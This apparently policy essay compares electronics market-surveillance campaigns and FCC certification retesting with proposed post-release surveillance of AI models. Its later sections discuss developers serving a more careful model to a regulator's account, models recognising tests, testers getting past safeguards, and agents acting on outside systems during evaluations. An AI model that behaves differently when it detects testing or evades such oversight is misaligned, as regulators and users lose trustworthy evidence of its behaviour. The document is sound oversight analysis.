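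In the LED floodlight campaign, by contrast, inspectors looked for products with a high probability of failing, according to EMC & LVD ADCO's *Report on the Joint Cross-Border EMC and LVD Market Surveillance Campaign* (2017). They favoured floodlights that were from new brands, had suspicious labels or unusual prices, or had drawn complaints.

| Campaign | Product | Models tested | Passed emission tests | Paperwork in order |
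|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | LED lighting | 166 | 61% | 29% |
| 2014 | Solar inverters | 55 | 33% | 38% |
| 2015 (run in 2016–17) | LED floodlights | 85 | 41% | 46% |
| 2018 | Power-line adapters | – | 26% | – |
| 2019 | Solar inverters | 12 | 25% | 33% |
| 2019–20 | LED lighting | 97 | 75% | 55% |
| 2020–21 | Microwave ovens | 62 | 79% | 69% |
| 2021–22 | USB hubs | 78 | 63% | 66% |

### Why these are not market-wide failure rates

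A targeted sample exaggerates how often products fail. Suppose 10% of floodlight models look suspicious and 60% of those fail, while only 10% of the other models fail. The failure rate across all models is

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15, or 15%

but inspectors who buy only suspicious models will report 60%. To work back to the true rate, they would need to know how common suspicious models are and how often the others fail, and the floodlight campaign measured neither.

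The quasi-random samples are better, but inspectors still choose the products instead of drawing them at random from a complete list. The results also count each product model once, so a hub that sold a million units has the same weight as one that sold 500.

Some samples are very small. Three of the 12 solar inverters tested in 2019 passed. Even if inspectors had chosen them at random, the 95% range for the true pass rate would run from about 5% to 57%. The apparent decline from 33% in 2014 means little, since one more pass would have made the 2019 rate 33% too. The evidence of improvement is stronger for LED lighting, where the pass rate rose by 14 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 25 points, though different countries took part and may have chosen products differently.

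A failure is also a poor measure of how much trouble a product causes. A hub slightly over the limit counts the same as one far above it. Four of the 13 microwave ovens that failed exceeded limits on voltage changes in the mains, which can make lights flicker but are a separate problem from radio noise.

Even a product that passes may disturb other equipment. The standard sets no emission limit for microwave ovens between 2.4 and 2.5 GHz, the band they use to heat food and some Wi-Fi networks use to communicate. Authorities measured 26 ovens in this band and found that emissions averaged 52 dB above the limit for neighbouring frequencies, or about 400 times the field strength that limit allows. EMC ADCO warned that this could disturb Wi-Fi equipment within about 3 m and asked the standards bodies to consider a limit.

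Market surveillance campaigns can expose weaknesses in a standard as well as in products. In 2011 the authorities tested LED lamps against limits on distortion of the mains current. These limits then applied to fluorescent lamps but not to low-power LEDs, and nearly half of the LED lamps exceeded them. The 2019 edition of the standard covers lighting from 5 watts upwards. An AI authority should likewise spend some of its time testing behaviour that the official evaluations leave out.

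### How well paperwork predicted a pass

In most campaigns, the authorities compared the emission results with the manufacturer's declaration of conformity. They checked whether the declaration identified the product, cited the right law and standards, and was signed.

| Campaign | Passed, with a correct declaration | Passed, with an incorrect or missing declaration |
|---|---|---|
| LED lighting, 2011 | 45 of 66 (68%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
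| Solar inverters, 2019 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| LED lighting, 2019–20 | 48 of 62 (77%) | 25 of 35 (71%) |
| Microwave ovens, 2020–21 | 46 of 53 (87%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| USB hubs, 2021–22 | 37 of 44 (84%) | 11 of 33 (33%) |

Across the five campaigns, 77% of products with a correct declaration passed, compared with 52% of the others. It is therefore reasonable to test products with bad paperwork first, especially among USB hubs. But nearly a quarter of the products with correct declarations exceeded a limit, and in the second LED campaign the lights with faulty declarations did slightly better than those with correct ones.

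The CE mark was even less informative. All 12 solar inverters carried one, and nine of them failed.

Authorities should probably treat an AI developer's safety framework similarly. They could give priority to testing models from developers whose frameworks lack required sections, because a developer that is careless with documents may also be careless with testing. They should not skip the test just because a framework is complete.

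### What the Commission's survey adds

These results seem at odds with the European Commission's evaluation of the directive, in which 78% of the 299 people and organisations who answered a survey question called the directive effective at reducing disturbance that stops equipment working properly. In a separate public consultation, 40% of 848 respondents called it ineffective, many of them radio amateurs.

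Both results depend heavily on who replied. Companies and industry associations supplied 56% of all survey responses, and only three national consumer associations took part. Respondents who work with the law every day know it well, but many also have an interest in keeping it.

The survey and the campaigns also measure different things. A campaign tests whether particular models meet a limit, while the survey records whether people think there is less interference than there would have been without the directive. Both results could be correct, because a law might make most manufacturers add filters while many products still slightly exceed the limit.

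Neither measures how much interference people experience at home. The Commission acknowledges that nobody measures disturbance systematically apart from the campaigns. Industry respondents argued that complaints had not risen despite a huge increase in electrical equipment, but many people never report interference. Measuring background noise at the same randomly chosen homes every few years would provide much better evidence.

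Survey respondents did criticize enforcement, saying that some countries inspected far less than others and relied too much on documents. Relying on documents is worrying because many products with correct declarations failed.

### How American certification bodies retest products

In the United States, the TCBs, the private bodies that certify radio equipment, do much of the routine checking. Each must test samples of some of the product types it has approved. The FCC's April 2026 order discusses testing a number of products equal to 5% of the certificates a TCB grants in a calendar year, and directs staff to clarify whether this is the requirement. At that rate, a TCB cannot know its quota until the year ends. If it had granted 1,000 certificates by early December and retested 50 products, granting another 200 before New Year would leave it ten tests short.

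If a TCB chose 5% of its products at random, a company with one non-compliant router would have a one in 20 chance of a retest. For a company with ten such products, the chance that the TCB would pick at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, or 40%

This is a useful deterrent for large manufacturers but a weak one for a company that sells a single product and then disappears.

Under this arrangement, a TCB also has to look for its own mistakes, which could annoy a customer. The TCB may request samples from the certificate holder instead of buying them anonymously from a shop.

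The FCC ordered its staff to revise the surveillance procedures, which date from April 2022. The new version must give TCBs a way to report both companies that refuse to supply samples and other TCBs whose surveillance seems deficient. Staff must also publish significant cases of non-compliance. The testing company SGS proposed that the FCC itself select the products and write to the certificate holders. The FCC agreed that it should be more active, but left the details to its staff.

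### Foreign sellers and online marketplaces

Finding a bad product is of limited use if a regulator cannot reach the company responsible. In 2024 the FCC proposed the maximum penalty against Eken, a Chinese maker of doorbell cameras, for false statements in its application. The FCC has had trouble delivering legal papers to several foreign companies in time under the Hague Service Convention, and some countries have not joined that treaty.

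Applicants for certification must already name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order adopted in July, asks for comments on whether to require a US-based party that would be liable for each certified product. It also asks for comments on expiry dates for approvals and a register of self-declared products.

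The same order makes online marketplaces responsible for some of the products sold on them. The FCC counts a marketplace as marketing a device if it lists the device and also provides a service such as storage, billing or delivery. About 73% of consumer electronics revenue in 2023 came from online sales, and the marketplaces are usually much easier to reach than the sellers. Retailers objected that a marketplace does not offer a product for sale if it never owns it. The FCC replied that auctioneers and estate agents also offer things they do not own.

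Marketplaces will also have to show the FCC identification number of certified devices. A marketplace that sells the device itself or handles it in a warehouse must ensure that the number is correct for that product, and has 180 days to comply after the order appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A marketplace that never handles the device has 270 days, and need only check that the number exists and make the seller certify that it is accurate. *eBay Warns Listings Without Required FCC IDs May Be Hidden October 13* (Morton, 2026) reports that eBay set its own earlier date for requiring the numbers.

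This should make crude evasion harder, but a dishonest seller can copy a valid number from another product. The rule also exempts used devices, small sellers and existing listings that nobody edits. Self-declared products have no FCC number, so the rule doesn't cover a noisy plug-in power supply.

The FCC declined to excuse marketplaces that did not know a device was unauthorised, but said it was unlikely to pursue one that had taken reasonable care and made an isolated mistake. Retailers said they had no meaningful way to check millions of products. The FCC pointed out that they had removed three million listings in six months under a voluntary programme, Operation Clean Carts.

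Cloud services that resell access to AI models, and websites that distribute model weights, could similarly be required to display a model's exact version and a link to its evaluation record, and to check that the developer had issued both. As with the FCC number, a valid version and link would not prove that the model supplied was the one the developer had assessed.

### Obtaining the model as customers get it

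To test an AI model after release, an authority would first open ordinary paid accounts and use the model through the same app or programming interface as other customers. It would also buy access through resellers, because they may run the model with different settings. If the developer knew which account belonged to the authority, it could give that account a more careful version of the model, much as a manufacturer might send a laboratory an unusually good sample. The authority should therefore use several accounts, change them often, and spread its tests over time.

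A developer's terms may forbid testers with ordinary accounts from trying to get round safeguards, and its monitoring may close their accounts if they try. The law would need to protect authorised testers from penalties for breaking those terms. If the monitoring blocked a tester, the authority should record the block as evidence that one safeguard worked, then continue from another account.

The authority could test every frontier model but not every way of using one, so it would have to sample languages, tools, prompts and access routes. It should keep two kinds of sample separate: one that resembles ordinary use, to estimate how often the model fails, and one that uses the methods of determined attackers, to find the worst case. If testers got past the safeguards in 30 of 100 determined attempts, that would not mean that 30% of ordinary conversations are dangerous, just as the floodlight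 failure rate cannot be applied to the whole market.

The authorities' shared database would also help here. Members of the international network of AI institutes could each take a few languages or access routes and record their choices there, so that together they cover more without repeating each other's work.

### Confirming which version answers

An inspector can check a USB hub's model number and photograph its circuit board. A customer of a hosted model sees only a name, and the developer can change the model behind that name overnight or serve different versions to different customers. Asking the model to identify itself would not reliably show which version is running, because its answers can be wrong.

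A developer could attach a version number to every answer, with a new number for each change to the weights, the standing instructions or the safety filters. The authority would compare the number with the developer's log. A false number would be a much clearer breach than a vague description of an update.

The authority could also check for itself by sending a fixed set of prompts at each visit. If the assessed version answers one prompt in a particular way 70% of the time and the live version does so 60% of the time, about 350 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large set of prompts could reveal smaller changes. The developer would have to keep the assessed version available for comparison. Matching answers would still be weaker evidence than inspecting the files on the developer's servers, since an update might affect only rare requests.

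### Retesting and ordering a correction

The authority would then repeat some of the evaluations the developer had relied on to release the model. It could choose some at random, so that the developer could not predict them, and others in response to complaints or incidents. If its score differed from the developer's, the authority would need the original code and logs to tell whether the model had changed or the setup was different.

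Customer access is suitable for testing safeguards, honesty and the behaviour of agents, but much less suitable for measuring dangerous capabilities. To measure those, the authority would still need the developer to supply a version with fewer safeguards. Using ordinary accounts and realistic tasks may make it harder for the model to recognise a test, but cannot guarantee that it behaves as it would with a real customer.

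If the authority confirmed a fault, it could ask the developer for an explanation and then order it to repair a filter, switch off a tool, return to an earlier version or withdraw the model. The authority should retest after each correction, using some prompts the developer had not seen. Otherwise the developer could block only the examples in the authority's report and leave the underlying fault unfixed.

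The floodlight campaign shows how much harder this is with physical goods. Checks on the 90 models led to 41 withdrawals, which stop further sales, and 13 bans on sale, mostly because of safety defects. There was only one recall, which asks customers to return what they have bought, so most floodlights already in people's homes presumably stayed there. Authorities ordered 30 of the 55 measures, and companies took the other 25 voluntarily.

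A developer that hosts its model can correct it for every customer at once, which is an advantage over electronics. But a sudden change can also cause harm. A hospital's software might depend on the withdrawn version, and an older replacement might have other faults. Unless the danger is urgent, the authority could restrict the affected feature and give customers a short period to prepare before withdrawing a version.

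### Incident reports and existing powers

An authority cannot test everything, so it also needs to hear when something goes wrong. California's SB 53 gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours.

The difference between reporting within 72 hours and within 15 days matters for a service with many users. If a model received a million similar requests a day and failed dangerously in one of every 100,000, it would produce 30 failures in 72 hours and 150 in 15 days. A developer may not understand the cause within 72 hours, so a short first report followed by a fuller one would be sensible. The developer would not have to fix the fault by either deadline.

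Interference complaints usually come from the person whose radio has stopped working, whereas AI incident reports come from the company whose model failed, and only if it noticed. A developer with good monitoring might report more incidents than a careless competitor with a more dangerous model. Regulators should be wary of ranking companies by their number of reports and ask how much traffic each company monitors. Employees, customers and outside researchers also need a way to report problems. In April the FCC ordered its staff to create a confidential channel for reporting problems, because companies may fear losing business if they complain openly.

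The EU's AI Office is best placed to act on such information, because it can test a model itself and then order it corrected or recalled. California and New York rely mainly on published frameworks, reports and fines, and the US government has no law specifically for blocking a dangerous model.

Rules limited to products on the market would also miss some serious cases. The 2026 incidents in which agents acted on outside systems happened during evaluations, so reporting duties need to cover models that a developer is still testing or using internally.

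### Released weights cannot be recalled

Correction works far less well once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can stop distributing the file, and an authority can ask websites to remove it, but neither can delete the copies on private computers. Suppose 100,000 people had downloaded the weights and 99% of them agreed to delete their copies. The remaining 1,000 people could keep using the model and, unlike the owners of a faulty USB hub, make copies for anyone else.

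An updated version would help users who want the fault fixed, but someone who values the fault, perhaps because it makes the safeguards easy to remove, would keep the old version.

Retesting published weights would still be worthwhile. Anyone can confirm which file they are testing, and evaluators can repeat the test years later without the developer's help. If evaluators found a new danger, the authority could reduce the harm by warning likely targets or asking other developers to delay releasing similar weights, though the published weights would remain available.

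### When one failure could be severe

The strongest objection to relying on market surveillance is that it can find a problem only after the product is on sale. This is acceptable for a USB hub, because a few more weeks of radio noise do little damage. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might do its worst harm before the first retest. If an authority tested monthly and faults appeared at random times, a fault would exist for about 15 days on average before the next test, and one capable user might need only an afternoon to exploit it. Fines would also come too late to prevent the harm.

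Checks after release complement the checks before it. A test before release cannot cover the updates, tools and uses that come later. Results from real use can also show whether the earlier tests predicted anything, which developers badly need to know while evaluation methods are immature. A developer that expects an independent retest also has less reason to exaggerate its first results.

The balance between checks before release and surveillance afterwards should depend on whether a failure can be undone. If a hosted model gives poor financial advice, an authority can find the pattern, order a correction and arrange compensation, so a light check before release may be enough. If the harm would be severe and irreversible, the developer needs convincing evidence before anyone outside gets access, and surveillance can only look for problems that the evidence did not reveal. Publishing the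 weights calls for the strictest check, because the developer also loses the power to correct the model.
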